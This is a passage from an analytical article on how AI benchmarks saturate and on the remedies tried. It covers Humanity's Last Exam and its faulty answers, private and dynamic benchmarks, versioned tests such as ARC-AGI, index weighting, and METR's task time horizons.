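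Akhtar and colleagues stress age more than any other factor. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend could easily be due to chance. The sample might also understate it, because a benchmark generally had to appear in at least five recent reports to be included, and companies may already have dropped many old, saturated tests.

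In a statistical model that included all the factors, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index. If the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 87%, the index is 0.87 for a test with 1,000 questions but 0.64 for one with 10,000. Using more questions is still sound advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.

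### Harder questions

The most common response to saturation is a harder test, as when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam to address saturation, according to Epoch AI. Nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 in prizes and supplied 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to screen submitted questions. A person reviewed a question only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done no better than guessing. Scale Labs reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed the screening. When the exam was published, the best score was 8%. The score was low partly because the screening had selected questions that models of the time got wrong.

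This kind of screening also tends to favour faulty questions, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong official answers that no model gave. All 3,500 would pass the screening and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers would then have to find mistakes in very specialised subjects.

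Scale AI offered rewards for reports of serious errors until 21 March 2025, and the organisers issued a revised set of 2,500 questions in May. FutureHouse criticised the chemistry and biology answers in July. Errors in a test matter more as models improve. A few hundred bad questions make little difference when a model fails 92% of the test, but they may account for many of its remaining mistakes when it fails 26%.

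In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. This score is not strictly comparable with the original 8%, because the questions had changed and testers use different parts of the exam. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, used only the 2,158 questions without pictures. But these differences are far too small to explain a rise of 66 points in less than two years. FrontierMath, another test built to be extremely hard, was useful for a similarly short time.

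The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since made HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Reporting the halves separately showed that the whole difference came from knowledge, where the models scored 58% and 50%, while both scored 78% on reasoning.

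Even a careful assessment of how long a test will stay useful can go out of date within months. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked Humanity's Last Exam first among 158 benchmarks, using reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index gives roughly equal weight to how well a test separates models, how much room for improvement remains and how many capable models have reported scores. The average score on the exam, weighted towards stronger models, was then about 38%. AIME 2025 came 16th even though its weighted average was already about 89%, because popularity raises a test's rank. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models.

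### Dropping easy questions and scoring more strictly

Organisers can also make an existing test look harder. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, had 70 problems in its second version. Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models can solve all 30 removed problems, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. The gap is wider on the shorter test, but in both cases Astra solves about four more problems than Opus. Removing problems that every model gets right saves money and makes a chart easier to read, but it adds no evidence about which model is better.

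Another way to spread out scores is to require models to succeed consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four closely related tasks. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly, but scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

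Some of this spread comes from the arithmetic of requiring all four answers in a family to be right. Suppose two models answer 98% and 96% of prompts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would get all four right about 92% and 85% of the time, so the gap grows from two points to seven. But there are only 136 families to score, and the standard error grows by about the same factor. The stricter score separates the models more reliably only if their mistakes are distributed differently, for instance if one model's are concentrated in a few families and the other's are spread across many. Consistency is still worth measuring, because anyone automating a task needs to know whether a model will get it right every time.

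### Private questions

Artificial Analysis has gone further than most testers in keeping questions secret. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. In version 5, released on 27 October 2026, tests with private questions or answers account for 60% of the score, up from 40% in version 4.2, according to the company, which publishes the weights in its methodology. The private tests cover coding, office projects, business software, physics and factual knowledge. The public tests include HLE-Diamond.

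The stated aim of the change was "to prevent gaming", and it widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from three points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The new index may include more tasks on which open-weight models are weak. Another possible reason is that developers of open-weight models had trained more heavily on public tests and lost this advantage when the questions were secret, but the results by test do not clearly support this. One of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, which is public, where China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but Kimi led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test.

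A better experiment would test the same models on public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis comes close to this with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private, and it chose the sample so that models would do about equally well on both parts. If later models do much better on the public part, contamination is a likely cause.

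Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam became widely known because people could examine the tasks. To test a proprietary model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so only the answers stay completely secret. Private questions are a good defence against memorised answers, but developers can still train models on similar tasks that they write themselves, and models can still approach the maximum score by getting better.

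### Continual renewal

A dynamic benchmark adds or replaces questions over time, so a model can't rely on answers it has already seen. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do this, yet Akhtar and colleagues measured their saturation indices at 0.99 and 0.77. New questions solve the memorisation problem, but if they are no harder than the old ones, scores can still bunch together as models improve.

Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers introduced in 2020, is also meant to raise the difficulty. People write examples that fool the current model, researchers train a new model on them, and people then try to fool the new one. Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing benchmarks regularly and mention Dynabench as somewhat resistant to saturation, but they did not include it in the 60 benchmarks they measured.

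In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt analysed this cycle mathematically. In each round of their basic model, researchers collect examples that the latest program gets wrong, add them to the earlier data and train a new program on the mixture. The paper proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. For example, a program of limited capacity may correct its newest mistakes but repeat some old ones. The result is worse if the people who label the examples disagree. A more complicated arrangement, in which the rounds branch and researchers combine the resulting programs, guarantees more progress but needs much more work.

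The proof describes what can happen but doesn't establish that it always will. It also concerns how much a model learns from the collected examples, not whether those examples can rank models. A dynamic test might stop producing better models and still show which existing model is best.

### Numbered versions

Continual changes to a benchmark make it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's. Numbered versions address this by keeping each set of tasks fixed until the next one replaces it. ARC-AGI, the test behind the ARC Prize, is a well-known example. François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Scores rose slowly for five years, until a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles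 of the same kind, and leading models initially scored in the single digits. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

The version numbers matter because the three versions of ARC-AGI test increasingly different things. A high score on the first does not imply that a system can explore an unfamiliar game, as the third requires. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made test that has stayed unsaturated for a long time, but they list it as a single entry that cites papers from 2019 and 2025. If a test's makers replace the puzzles whenever models start to score well, the test can be listed as unsaturated indefinitely even though each version saturates.

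The Intelligence Index changed even faster. Its fourth major version, released in January 2026, replaced several saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, and GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June. By August Claude Opus 5 had 63, partly because Artificial Analysis had raised scores slightly by making its grading more reliable. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, but this lower score doesn't show that models got worse, because the index had changed.

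Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index along with version 5 to follow models on one continuous scale. Having two indexes is sensible, because a test that separates the current leading models needs different questions from one that measures change over several years.

The organisers of a composite index also have to choose its weights again for each new version, as with GLUE. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point. Opus was four points ahead on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and four points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, each of which counts for 15% of the index. If the organisers had given FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, roughly enough to erase the lead. Six models led at least one of the nine tests.

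### Planned retirement

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the start when they will revise or retire a test, for example once chance alone could explain the differences between the top models. Few tests have such a rule, and their makers can rarely enforce one. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated", but anyone can still run its questions and advertise the result.

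A saturated test can also be worth keeping. If it is a valid measure of a useful skill, a cluster of scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered that skill, and developers can keep running the test to check that a new model has not become worse. The test may also separate small, cheap models long after the largest ones have reached the ceiling. Organisers should stop using it to rank the leading models, but they could do this without withdrawing the data, by listing every model above a certain score as equal.

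### Tasks that are too hard to measure

All of these remedies require someone to write tasks that are difficult for the best models and then judge the results. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) considers this harder than raising scores, writing in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard".

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and testing the model on them. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids one cause of saturation. But METR can only measure a model's horizon if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's well-known chart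 might soon be obsolete.

In November 2026 METR reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills had become harder to measure. In March 2025 the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks, measured by how long tasks take a skilled person, had been about an hour. The best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow roughly tenfold in a year, so by late 2027 METR would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. It would have to pay several people to complete each task to find out how long it takes.

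Human comparisons are also becoming less useful. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Comparing a model's result with a person's can show that the model did better, but not how much further the result could be improved.

Much of the important work in AI research, such as choosing which experiment to run or deciding whether a surprising result is real, has no answer a program can check. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. To measure that improvement precisely, evaluators need experts who can agree on what good work looks like, and those experts may take as long to judge a weeks-long project as they once took to complete a benchmark task.
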